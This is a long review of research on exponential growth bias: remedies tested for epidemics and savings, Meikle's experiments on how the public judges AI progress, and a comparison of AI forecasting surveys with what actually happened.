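Doubling times make the arithmetic much easier. A quantity that doubles every 3 days doubles ten times in 30 days, so a student can start from roughly 1,000 and count 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to about a million. A student who reads "26% a day" has to multiply by 1.26 thirty times, which few people can do in their heads.

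Levy and Tasoff's model also predicts an improvement, because people can neglect less compounding over ten steps than over thirty, but the predicted improvement is small. An accuracy parameter (a) of 0.31 reproduces the median answer of 15,000 from students who read the growth rate, but it predicts only about 21,000 for those who read the doubling time, whose median answer was 256,000. Many students probably worked through some or all of the doublings instead of judging the growth by feel.

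Students did better still when asked how long an epidemic would take to reach a given size. With either wording, the median student correctly answered that the fast epidemic would reach a million cases in 30 days. The median estimate of 15,000 cases implies accounting for only 39% of the exponent, and someone who did that here would have answered 76 days.

Some of this success may be luck. The students who read growth rates gave median answers of 30, 90 and 60 days, all whole months, so many may have guessed a round number that happened to be close. The question also supplied the figure of a million cases, so a student could answer it well without realizing that 974 cases can become a million in a month.

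Doubling times helped least when students estimated how many cases the measures would prevent, the question that matters most for policy. Even with doubling times, 87% guessed too low. The correct answer is the number of cases without the measures minus the number with them, so a student's answer should equal the difference between their own estimates of those two numbers. Schonger and Sele tested whether it did in a 2021 paper that reanalysed two of the four groups from 2020. Among students who were asked the question about prevented cases first, answers averaged about 37% of that difference with growth rates and 14% with doubling times.

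When students had already estimated the two epidemics separately, the figures were 69% and 81%. Estimating the parts first therefore seems to help too, and people may need to do it even when they know the doubling times.

### Warnings and small steps

Lammers and colleagues tested two short instructions on Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one experiment, they warned half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine a constant rise in cases, and told them that US cases were doubling every three days. All participants then estimated the counts for the previous seven days. Those given this instruction made estimates that curved upwards more, but still fell short of the real growth. They also supported social distancing more. It is unclear whether the warning or the doubling time made the difference, since participants read both together.

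In the other experiment, Lammers and colleagues told everyone the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. The control group estimated only the count 15 days ahead. The other group first estimated the counts 3, 6, 9 and 12 days ahead, and their final estimates were 173% higher, or nearly three times the control group's. This group also showed more support for social distancing and a lockdown. A statistical analysis indicated that the higher estimates accounted for the greater support, although writing down five rising numbers may also have made the danger feel more real.

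Working forward one year at a time did not help in the 1975 pollution experiment, where participants had to estimate the growth factor themselves. The American participants knew that cases doubled at each step, so they only had to multiply by two. Small steps help people project growth when they already know the rate.

The political scientists Sebastian Jäckle and Felix Ettensperger repeated the experiment in November 2020 with 124 students in introductory methods courses in Germany, and described it in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22 and 50,000 on March 25, then estimated the number on April 9. The 61 students in the treatment group also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and could write down intermediate results. Their average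 estimate was 142% higher than that of the 63 students in the control group.

The German treatment divided the problem into steps and also told students which kind of growth to assume. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge this, but argue that by late 2020 nearly everyone had heard that the virus spread exponentially. They also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10–15% of those participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Careless answers tend to raise an average, since a guess can be millions too high but cannot fall below zero. This makes the 173% figure less reliable, but the German result suggests that the effect is real.

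Afterwards, the students rated their approval of four restrictions from 1 to 10. The treatment group rated contact limits about 0.8 points higher, with little or no difference for closing restaurants, wearing masks or teaching partly online. After a standard correction for testing four restrictions, even the result for contact limits would fall just short of statistical significance. The Americans' greater support for distancing makes that result more credible.

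Neither experiment made people better forecasters. In the German question, five doublings from 50,000 give 1.6 million cases on April 9, 2020, but the actual count on April 10 was about 506,000 because growth had slowed. A student who followed the instructions perfectly would have predicted about three times the actual number. The remedy teaches people to project a constant growth rate correctly, but in a real epidemic they still have to judge how long that rate will last.

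### Graphs

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Florian Hutzler and colleagues at the University of Salzburg tested whether a logarithmic scale helps people project exponential growth. In April 2020, they showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of five imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Every volunteer saw each epidemic on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, and with the axis ending both at 1,000, which suited the data, and at 10,000, as on a chart that includes a country with a much larger outbreak.

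The linear graphs with the taller axis produced the lowest estimates, because the small outbreak looked almost flat. On the logarithmic scale, the height of the axis made no difference. The logarithmic graphs gave nearly correct estimates when growth averaged 31% a day, and they were more accurate than the linear ones at 34%. For growth of 36% to 38%, they had no consistent advantage over a linear graph with a suitable axis, and people underestimated the epidemic with both types of graph.

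The design may have made the logarithmic scale look slightly more effective than it is. Hutzler and colleagues made the growth rate fall slowly, as it had in the real epidemic, so the line on the logarithmic graph bent slightly downwards. Anyone who extended the most recent part of the line straight ahead would have forecast somewhat too high, offsetting part of the usual underestimate.

A drawback of logarithmic graphs is that people misread them. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), researchers at Vilnius University randomly gave 95 students a linear or a logarithmic graph of imaginary daily COVID-19 cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. When asked for Spain's figure on day 6, 86% of those with the linear graph chose the right answer, compared with 42% of those with the logarithmic one. Many of the students who misread the logarithmic graph took a point halfway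 between the marks for 100 and 1,000 to mean 500, when the correct option was 300.

The logarithmic graph was better for predictions. The Czech outbreak followed the same path as the Spanish one but started later, and 96% of students with the logarithmic graph recognized this, compared with 60% of those with the linear graph. When students estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10, however, those with the linear graph guessed too low on average and those with the logarithmic graph guessed too high. Earlier studies may have disagreed about which scale is better because some asked people to describe a graph and others asked them to predict from it.

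The researchers then showed each group two slides explaining its graph and asked the same questions again. The slides for the logarithmic graph explained that each labelled mark was ten times the one before and that the smaller marks in between were unevenly spaced. The table gives the results for the questions that each graph had made difficult.

| Question | Humanities students, before → after | Computer science students, before → after |
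|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: read a value | 50% → 58% correct | 35% → 89% correct |
| Logarithmic: say when cases rose more | 42% → 73% correct | 42% → 96% correct |
| Logarithmic: say how the gap between countries changed | 50% → 54% correct | 58% → 89% correct |
| Linear: predict cases on day 10 (correct answer 640) | 282 → 406 on average | 414 → 615 on average |

The computer science students made as many mistakes as the humanities students at first but improved much more after seeing the slides, so mathematical training may help people mainly when something reminds them to use it. The effect of the slides themselves is uncertain because the second set of graphs had extra labels and gridlines, the questions were the same both times, and no group answered twice without seeing the slides. Some students may have improved because the graphs were clearer or because they looked more carefully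 the second time.

Levy and Tasoff found in a randomized trial that showing people a graph of compound growth did not make their answers more accurate. After 569 participants had answered ten questions about savings, 185 of them, chosen at random, saw a graph under each further question. It showed how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate over any period the participant chose, which made the simplest questions almost trivial to answer. Among people who had ignored compounding in the first ten questions, 59% of those with the graph did so again, compared with 62% of those without it.

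Levy and Tasoff suggest that the people the graph could have helped were already using other tools. That is hard to reconcile with how few of their participants reported using an online calculator. Many people may not have consulted the graph, because those who trust their own answers see no need for help.

### Calculators and rules of thumb

Giving people a calculator doesn't reduce the bias if they don't know what to calculate. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked 99 undergraduates how much money regular monthly deposits would produce. They gave some students a calculator with instructions to use it and told the others to guess. The two groups' median answers were almost the same. For $400 a month at 10% a year for 40 years, both were about $2.2 million too low.

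Most of the students with calculators added up the deposits and then added 10% once, as if 40 years of saving earned a single year's interest. All of them believed they would have done worse without the calculator.

Eric Eisenstein and Stephen Hoch taught people to estimate doubling times with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. McKenzie and Liersch report that this reduced errors on questions about a single investment, such as the value of $1,000 after 24 years at 9%. By the rule, the money doubles every 8 years, so it doubles three times and reaches $8,000. The exact figure is $7,911, and someone who ignored compounding would answer $3,160. Doubling times also helped Swiss students in another trial.

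No equally simple rule exists for regular saving, because each deposit grows for a different length of time. McKenzie and Liersch therefore drew people's attention to the exponential growth of savings instead of trying to improve their calculations. Both students and employees of a large American company became more motivated to save for retirement, although people who learn that their savings will grow faster than they thought could decide to save less.

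### Projections and lessons for real savers

Two field experiments measured what people did with their own money. *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?* (Goda, Manchester and Sojourner, 2013) reports an experiment with nearly 17,000 employees of the University of Minnesota. The researchers randomly divided the university's departments into four groups. Employees in the first group received nothing, and those in the second received a brochure with general advice on saving for retirement. The third group's brochure added projections of how extra contributions would increase their savings, and the fourth group's added projections of both savings and retirement income.

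Over the next six months, 5.3% of the employees who received income projections changed their contributions, compared with 4.1% of the control group, who received nothing. Average saving among everyone sent the projections, including those who changed nothing, rose by $85 a year more than in the control group. The increases for the other brochures, $36 for general advice and $60 for advice with projected savings, were not statistically significant.

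The difference between the income projections and the general advice was not statistically significant either, so it is unclear whether the projections themselves changed anyone's saving or whether it took the whole package of advice and numbers. The projections may also have corrected a mistake other than exponential growth bias. Goda's *How Do Retirement Income Projections Affect Saving Behavior?* concludes that people on average overestimate the retirement income that their current saving will produce, whereas people with exponential growth bias should underestimate it. Some employees may have saved more because the projections were lower than they had hoped.

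Among the 22% of employees who answered a follow-up survey, the income projections had less effect on those who had trouble paying their bills, put off planning or preferred to live for today. Financial literacy made little difference to the effect. These results suggest that lack of money and procrastination also held people back, so understanding how savings grow may not be enough.

In *Financial illiteracy and pension contributions*, Song (2020) tested a more intensive remedy in rural China, where farmers could choose to pay between 100 and 500 yuan a year into a subsidized pension. Song randomly divided more than 1,000 households into three groups and visited all of them to explain the scheme. The control group received only this explanation and a survey. In the calculation group, Song also worked out the pension each level of contribution would produce for someone who started at 30.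 In the education group, people answered questions about compound interest, learned the correct answers and the principle behind them, then saw the same calculations.

The control group contributed an average of 133 yuan that year. The calculations alone raised contributions by 20 to 25 yuan, or 15–19%, and the lesson together with the calculations raised them by 49 to 53 yuan, or about 40%. These figures come from the local government's payment records rather than from what people said they would do.

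Song gives three reasons to think that the lesson worked by improving people's understanding. Its effect was larger among people who had underestimated compound interest than among those who had overestimated it. In a later survey, people in the education group also understood compound interest better. The two treatments had similar effects on people of about 30, but the lesson had a larger effect on people in their forties. The calculations described someone who started at 30, so older farmers had to adapt them to their own age. Those who had learned the principle were apparently better able to do so.

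The size of the effect is harder to explain. Someone who pays 100 yuan a year for 15 years from the age of 30, with a yearly subsidy of 30 yuan, gets about 299 yuan a year from these savings after 60. Someone who ignored compounding would expect about 265 yuan at the scheme's 2.5% interest. The government also pays a basic pension of 960 yuan a year, so the error in the total pension is less than 3%. Correcting such a small error seems unlikely to raise contributions by 40% by itself. Some farmers may have ignored interest altogether and expected only 168 yuan a year from their savings. More than half had said they did not know the answer to the simplest question about compound interest. The lesson may also have made the scheme seem more trustworthy, or the longer conversation may have made people pay more attention to it.

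### Making lenders do the calculation

Laws can reduce the harm the bias causes without changing how people think. US Truth in Lending rules require lenders to state a loan's annual percentage rate (APR), so borrowers don't have to infer the rate from the payments, as respondents to the 1977 and 1983 surveys had to.

The main evidence that disclosure works is Stango and Zinman's finding that enforcing it narrowed the gap in interest rates between the most and least biased borrowers. The rates people pay matter more to them than their scores on a test. But disclosure was not randomly assigned, and the result does not show that borrowers understood compounding any better. Lenders may have found it harder to overcharge people who could compare stated rates.

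Schonger and Sele doubt that stating the APR is enough, because people who know a growth rate still underestimate the growth. They suggest that lenders might also have to state the doubling time, or the total amount the borrower will owe, which the borrower would then not have to calculate.

From January 2015, the UK's financial regulator limited what payday lenders could charge to 0.8% simple interest a day. With simple interest, debt grows in a straight line, so borrowers who ignore compounding, as many people do, still get the cost right.

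### Better answers, changed attitudes and changed behaviour

The table shows which outcomes the researchers measured, and how long after the remedy they stopped measuring.

| Remedy | Answers | Attitudes | Behaviour | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times (Switzerland) | Better | Not measured | Not measured | Same session |
| Estimating in steps (US) | Better | More support for distancing | Not measured | Same session |
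| Estimating in steps (Germany) | Better | More support for one restriction of four | Not measured | Same session |
| Logarithmic scale (Austria) | Better at some growth rates | Not measured | Not measured | Same session |
| Slides on reading graphs (Lithuania) | Better, without a control group | Not measured | Not measured | Same session |
| Graph of compound growth (US) | No change | Not measured | Not measured | Same survey |
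| Brochure with income projections (US) | Not tested | More confidence about retirement planning | $85 a year more saved | Six months |
| Lesson on compound interest (China) | Better | Not measured | 40% higher contributions | That year's contribution |

Only Song measured both what people understood and what they did. The German and American experiments with steps link participants' answers to their attitudes, but the researchers did not check whether participants went on to meet fewer people. An effect of 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, measured minutes after the exercise, could easily fade before it changed anyone's plans. Employees in the Minnesota experiment saved more, but the researchers did not test whether the employees had become better at judging growth, so the higher saving is not evidence that the brochure reduced the bias.

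People can keep up a change in behaviour after forgetting the lesson that prompted it. An employee who raises a regular pension contribution will keep saving more until they change it again. The Chinese farmers chose a contribution every year, so a lasting effect would require them to remember the lesson or repeat last year's choice out of habit. Accuracy tests in the same session as the lesson cannot show whether people will do either.

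Saving more also does not always make people better off. Some people cannot afford to, and Goda and colleagues point out that a weak response to their brochures may be sensible. Song used a model of lifetime spending to assess whether the farmers benefited, and estimated that the lesson raised their lifetime wellbeing by 8.6%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people weigh present against future spending.

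### Whether remedies carry over to new problems

Rewording a problem helps people only with that problem. The Swiss students who read doubling times did not learn to convert growth rates themselves, and they still badly underestimated how many cases slowing the epidemic would avoid. A ready-made projection likewise helps only with the case it covers, and the calculation group's figures did not match the ages of its older farmers.

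General teaching about exponential growth reduces the bias less than one might hope. McKenzie and Liersch found that students who understood compound interest were no better at appreciating how regular savings grow than students who did not know what it was. Most of the German students had recently studied exponential functions at school, and they had followed eight months of news about the pandemic. Without the instructions, they still underestimated the growth about as badly as the Americans had in March.

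The rule of 72 applies more widely because people can use it on any constant growth rate, whether of a debt, a city or an epidemic. It doesn't help with problems that involve regular deposits or a changing rate. Song's lesson is the best evidence that understanding can carry over to new problems, since people in their forties used it to judge a case that the calculations had not covered. But they did so minutes later, in a decision about the same pension, which is much closer to the lesson than a different kind of growth would be.

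All of these remedies also rely on someone having already identified the process as exponential. Outside an experiment, people have to recognize exponential growth for themselves and notice when growth stops being exponential. Schonger and Sele recommend teaching students to choose between linear, exponential, S-shaped and other curves before calculating. The Lithuanian slides came closest to this by pointing out that outbreaks differ in size and timing, but the students then answered the same questions about the same three countries.

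## Experiments on how people judge AI progress

Nearly all the experiments on exponential growth bias concern money, epidemics or plain series of numbers. The main attempt to test it on AI is a set of six studies by Nathan Meikle, then a doctoral student in business administration at the University of Utah. In *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), Meikle argued that exponential growth bias makes people underestimate how fast AI improves, and that motivated reasoning makes them doubt consequences they would dislike, such as mass unemployment. He recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and paid them 10 to 30 cents each.

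### Tasks that computers could already do

In September 2017, Meikle gave 213 people a list of 12 tasks. For each one, they named the year in which computers or robots would be able to do it, or had first been able to. By Meikle's account, computers had already done four of the tasks:

| Task | Year computers did it | Median answer | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
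| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants put each of these achievements in the future. Their median predictions ranged from 2025 to 2030 for four tasks that computers had arguably done already, such as writing news articles that readers can't distinguish from human work.

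This is good evidence that people were behind on the news about AI, but weak evidence of exponential growth bias. Someone who doesn't follow a field will be a few years out of date whether it improves quickly or slowly. The poker victory was only months old when Meikle asked about it. The answer about cancer may not be a mistake, because Meikle cites a television report in which IBM's Watson recommended the same treatments as doctors for 99% of 1,000 cancer patients, which is a different task from identifying the cancer. More recently, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and again found limited knowledge of AI and automation.

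People may also underestimate AI because they judge it as they would a person. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found in experiments that people who see an AI fail an easy task take this as strong evidence of low ability. That is a sensible inference about a human, but AI systems often fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones. Someone who reasons this way would underestimate AI even if it had stopped improving.

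Meikle tested compound growth on a separate group from the one that gave the dates, so he could not check whether the people who did worst on compound growth also gave the latest dates. That check could have connected the wrong dates with exponential growth bias.

### When human-level AI will arrive

Next, Meikle compared the public with experts. Each of 388 people answered one of two questions that researchers had earlier put to AI experts. One asked when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other asked when a computer would pass a version of the Turing test, in which a person types questions for an hour and can't tell whether the answers come from a human. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The medians were:

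| Question and group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI: public | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Human-level AI: experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test: public | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test: experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Meikle had predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts. None of the six was later, and five were earlier.

The experts' forecasts are a weak benchmark. The Turing test dates come from 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. They answered on paper and not anonymously, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014). The dates for human-level AI come from Müller and Bostrom's own survey, which 170 of 550 experts answered. Both groups answered between four and eight years before Meikle's participants,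 and Meikle couldn't test the differences from the experts' dates statistically because he had only the experts' medians. But people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers do, which makes it more striking that the public's dates were no later.

Newer surveys give mixed results. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public gave the same median year, 2050, for a 50% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist. For 2034, the public's median probability was 30% and the researchers' was 25%. These forecasts concern whether AI has experiences, which is a different question from what it can do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the American public expected human-level AI soon in a 2023 survey. Swedes were more sceptical. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 28.4% of 1,026 people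 expected AGI, and they put it more than 20 years away.

In one of Meikle's first two studies, the median participant thought that computers would identify cancers in 2030. In the other, similar participants gave a 50% chance that a computer would pass for human in conversation by the same year. These answers are hard to reconcile if people reason from a rate of growth. People may instead have a loose sense of how far off "the future" is and place any impressive achievement there.

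The gap between public and expert forecasts also depends on the question. In a pilot survey, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had told him it would probably not happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle took this as a sign that the public underestimated the pace of change, but 2025 has passed and humans still do most of the driving.

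### Growth in a bank account

In the third study, Meikle measured exponential growth bias directly. He told 455 people that a bank would deposit $1 for them and pay a fixed return each year. They had to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating it. Each person saw one of six rates, from 10% to 500%. The table shows four of the rates.

| Yearly return | Balance after 20 years | Guessed too low | Balance after 40 years | Guessed too low |
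|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45.26 | 79% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 80% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At the two highest rates, between 94% and 99% guessed too low.

Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth speeds up and the horizon lengthens. He measured error in dollars, which would rise with the correct balance even if the percentage error stayed the same, but the conclusion also holds for percentage error. At 10% a year, the median error was 55% of the correct balance after 20 years and 73% after 40. At 25%, it was 76% and 99%. At 50% over 40 years, his figures imply a median guess of about $135, when the correct balance was $11.1 million. Straight-line growth would give $21, so the typical person allowed for some compounding, but far too little.

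The result fits decades of earlier work, but it isn't about AI. Meikle argues that because computing power has doubled about every two years for half a century, and people underestimate this kind of growth, they must also underestimate AI. He compares the growth in computing power to his 50% and 100% conditions, though doubling every two years is only 41% a year. More importantly, his participants knew the growth rate and knew that it would last. People thinking about AI don't know the rate or whether it will last, and more computing power doesn't improve AI's abilities at a fixed rate. Meikle also acknowledges that outside an experiment, people can calculate where a trend leads instead of relying on intuition.

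### Conclusions people would rather not accept

The last three studies tested for motivated reasoning, which should appear only when people dislike where the growth leads, whereas exponential growth bias should affect welcome and unwelcome growth alike. Motivated reasoning can also persist even when someone else does the arithmetic.

In the fourth study, 802 people compared the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees. They chose one of six statements about who was ahead and by how much, from 100 times to a million times. Then they chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. Meikle calculated what the two answers implied after 50 years and showed participants the result. For example, a person who thought humans were 1,000 times as intelligent as computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, would see that computers would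 become about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7.

The fifth study gave 639 people four predictions, such as "By 2040, the only cars on the road will be self-driving cars." One group read only the predictions. A second group read them with a pleasant consequence (people could sleep or watch films on the way), and a third with an unpleasant one (people would no longer be allowed to drive).

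In the sixth study, 909 people read that computers would either help or replace humans in 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs in 2018, and that this number would grow by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. They then rated how much they agreed that computers would do the same in essentially all jobs by a stated year, bringing either widespread prosperity or widespread poverty. The table gives the average agreement in each study.

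| What participants rated | Less unwelcome version | Unwelcome version |
|---|---|---|
| Computers compared with chimpanzees or with humans in 50 years | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| The same, only people who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.89 | 4.31 |
| Predictions with a pleasant or an unpleasant consequence | 4.15 | 3.66 |
| Computers helping in all jobs or replacing humans in them | 4.09 | 3.48 |

All these differences are statistically significant but small. Which version a person read explained about 1% of the variation in the first row and about 3% in the others. In the last two studies, a randomly chosen person who read the pleasant version would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the version had no effect.

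Meikle describes participants as rejecting the unwelcome implications, but that is too strong for the fourth study, in which people who read about computers and humans averaged 4.29, slightly toward agreement.

The second row is the better test. At 1% growth, anyone who started with humans ahead would read that humans would still be ahead after 50 years, which few would find unwelcome. At 50% or more, computers end up at least 600 times as intelligent whatever the starting point. Even at those rates, people could find the claim about chimpanzees easier to believe without wishful thinking, because computers already play chess and answer questions in words. Meikle also concedes that participants may not have placed human and computer intelligence on one scale.

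His participants had another good reason for doubt, since they had said how fast computers improve each year but not that this pace would last for 50 years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar prediction outside an experiment. It extrapolates from a doubling time of seven months to AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, by 2030, but cautions that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. It is unclear what "5,000 times as capable" would mean, so someone who doubts such a figure is not necessarily biased.

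In the fifth study, average agreement was 4.16 for the bare predictions and 4.15 for those with a pleasant consequence, so pleasant consequences did not make people more willing to believe a prediction. Unpleasant ones made people more doubtful, though part of that drop could come from the added claim itself. A person can expect every car to drive itself and still doubt that governments would forbid human driving. The pleasant version also adds a claim, that passengers could sleep, but it is easier to accept.

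The sixth study contains an arithmetic error. Meikle gave the years in which computers would reach all 125 million jobs as 4516, 2101 and 2055 for the three growth rates. But 50,000 jobs growing by 50% a year would pass 125 million by 2038. Reaching that number in 2055 would take growth of only about 24% a year, so participants in the fastest-growth group rated a milder claim than their growth rate implied.

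Agreement in the sixth study fell only from 3.99 with the slowest growth to 3.63 with the fastest, although the fastest growth brought the end of human-only work forward by almost 25 centuries. Many participants were therefore probably reacting to the general idea and paying little attention to the date.

Meikle also expected the unwelcome wording to have a bigger effect when growth was faster, because the two biases might reinforce each other. He found evidence for each bias separately, but no significant interaction between them (p = 0.28). He suggests that the sample may have been too small. With about 150 people per condition, below his usual target of 200, he could have missed a modest effect.

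Boffa and colleagues found widespread public pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market, despite wishful thinking. In a Gallup poll that Meikle cites, most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own, which suggests that people can be pessimistic in general but optimistic about themselves.

### The 2024 article

Meikle later published on the subject with Bryan Bonner, his doctoral supervisor. Their six-page article, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, appeared in the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024. A University of Kansas news release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. In one of the main findings, which matches the dissertation's fourth study, people rejected the unwelcome implications of growth rates they had predicted themselves. But the release also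 quotes a question that is not in the dissertation, in which people imagine AI equal to humans in intelligence 20 years from now and say how positive they feel about that future. The article therefore seems to combine older and newer material, and it does not independently confirm all six studies.

The release also shows how easily people underestimate exponential growth. To explain the bias, Meikle compares a billion dollars with a penny doubled 64 times, which the release gives as "more than 184 billion dollars". The actual amount is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

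### Asking people to extend the real trend

Later experiments have tested how people react to dates for AI rather than how they project its growth. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The 2,440 participants were generally no more worried about losing jobs when the date was closer, and no more willing to support retraining or a universal basic income.

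UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than the earlier dates. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when the 2026 date was two years away. Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation, since people may have dismissed the nearest threat because it was the most unwelcome. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also doesn't show how people judge exponential growth, because participants were given the dates instead of estimating them.

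No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have given ordinary people real data on AI progress and asked them to continue it. The closest study is a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to predict near-term progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The survey was not designed to test for exponential growth bias, and a low forecast could come from misjudging the growth, expecting progress to slow or knowing little about the subject.

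An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same curve to two randomly assigned groups, labelled as AI progress for one and as an unfamiliar quantity for the other. Both groups would predict a later value and give the growth rate they expect. If both made equally low predictions while expecting the rate to hold, exponential growth bias would be the likely cause. If only the AI group's predictions were low, the cause would lie in what people believe or want to believe about AI.

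Such an experiment would still cover only growth at a steady rate. *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024) found that people give less thought to how much unexpected events can speed a trend up than to how much they can slow it down. Its examples include carbon emissions and stock prices, but no one has tested whether people make the same mistake about AI.

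## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

People who follow AI closely have recorded numerical forecasts, and some of the deadlines have passed. These forecasters are used to graphs and growth rates, so their mistakes are poor evidence of how the public would extend a curve. The mistakes do show where informed people underestimated or overestimated AI progress.

### Forecasts for 2025

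In late 2024, the online publication AI Digest invited people to predict what AI would do by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the 421 participants' answers. Some 73% of participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress.

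Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Others were about effects outside the laboratory, such as AI companies' revenue.

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
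| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The largest error was on Cybench. Among respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had not extrapolated earlier scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerously good at hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, partly because respondents expected scores to rise through the steep middle of an S-shaped curve.

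Some of the accuracy came from information released after the survey opened. OpenAI soon announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72%. People who answered after the announcement had a much easier task. Benchmark scores with a maximum of 100% are also a weak test of exponential growth bias, because they cannot grow exponentially for long.

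The median forecast of annualized AI revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by 12, was only about half the actual figure. The forecast was about $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure of $4.7 billion. That starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Multiplying this by 3.4 gives $22 billion, so the old figure explains some of the miss. Most of the rest came from the growth rate, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew almost fivefold.

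Public concern, by contrast, rose much less than respondents expected. Epoch AI suspects that many chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for cyberattacks and for models acting on their own, and it raised both. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the median forecast was only a 30% chance of a higher rating, but OpenAI raised that one too.

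Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Nearly all her benchmark forecasts were too high, while her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low. She notes that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

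AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a survey of forecasts about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score the forecasts until 2026 ends.

### The 2022 tournament

An earlier set of forecasts was much less accurate about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

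| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. If forecasters had trouble imagining fast growth in general, they should have underestimated carbon capture too. Different beliefs about AI and carbon capture explain the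 pattern better.

Individual forecasters did no better overall than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such algorithms. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

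Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast AI benchmark results more accurately than the earlier group, perhaps because they had already seen several years of rapid progress. They also forecast only one year ahead and were different people, so the comparison does not show that any individual forecaster improved.

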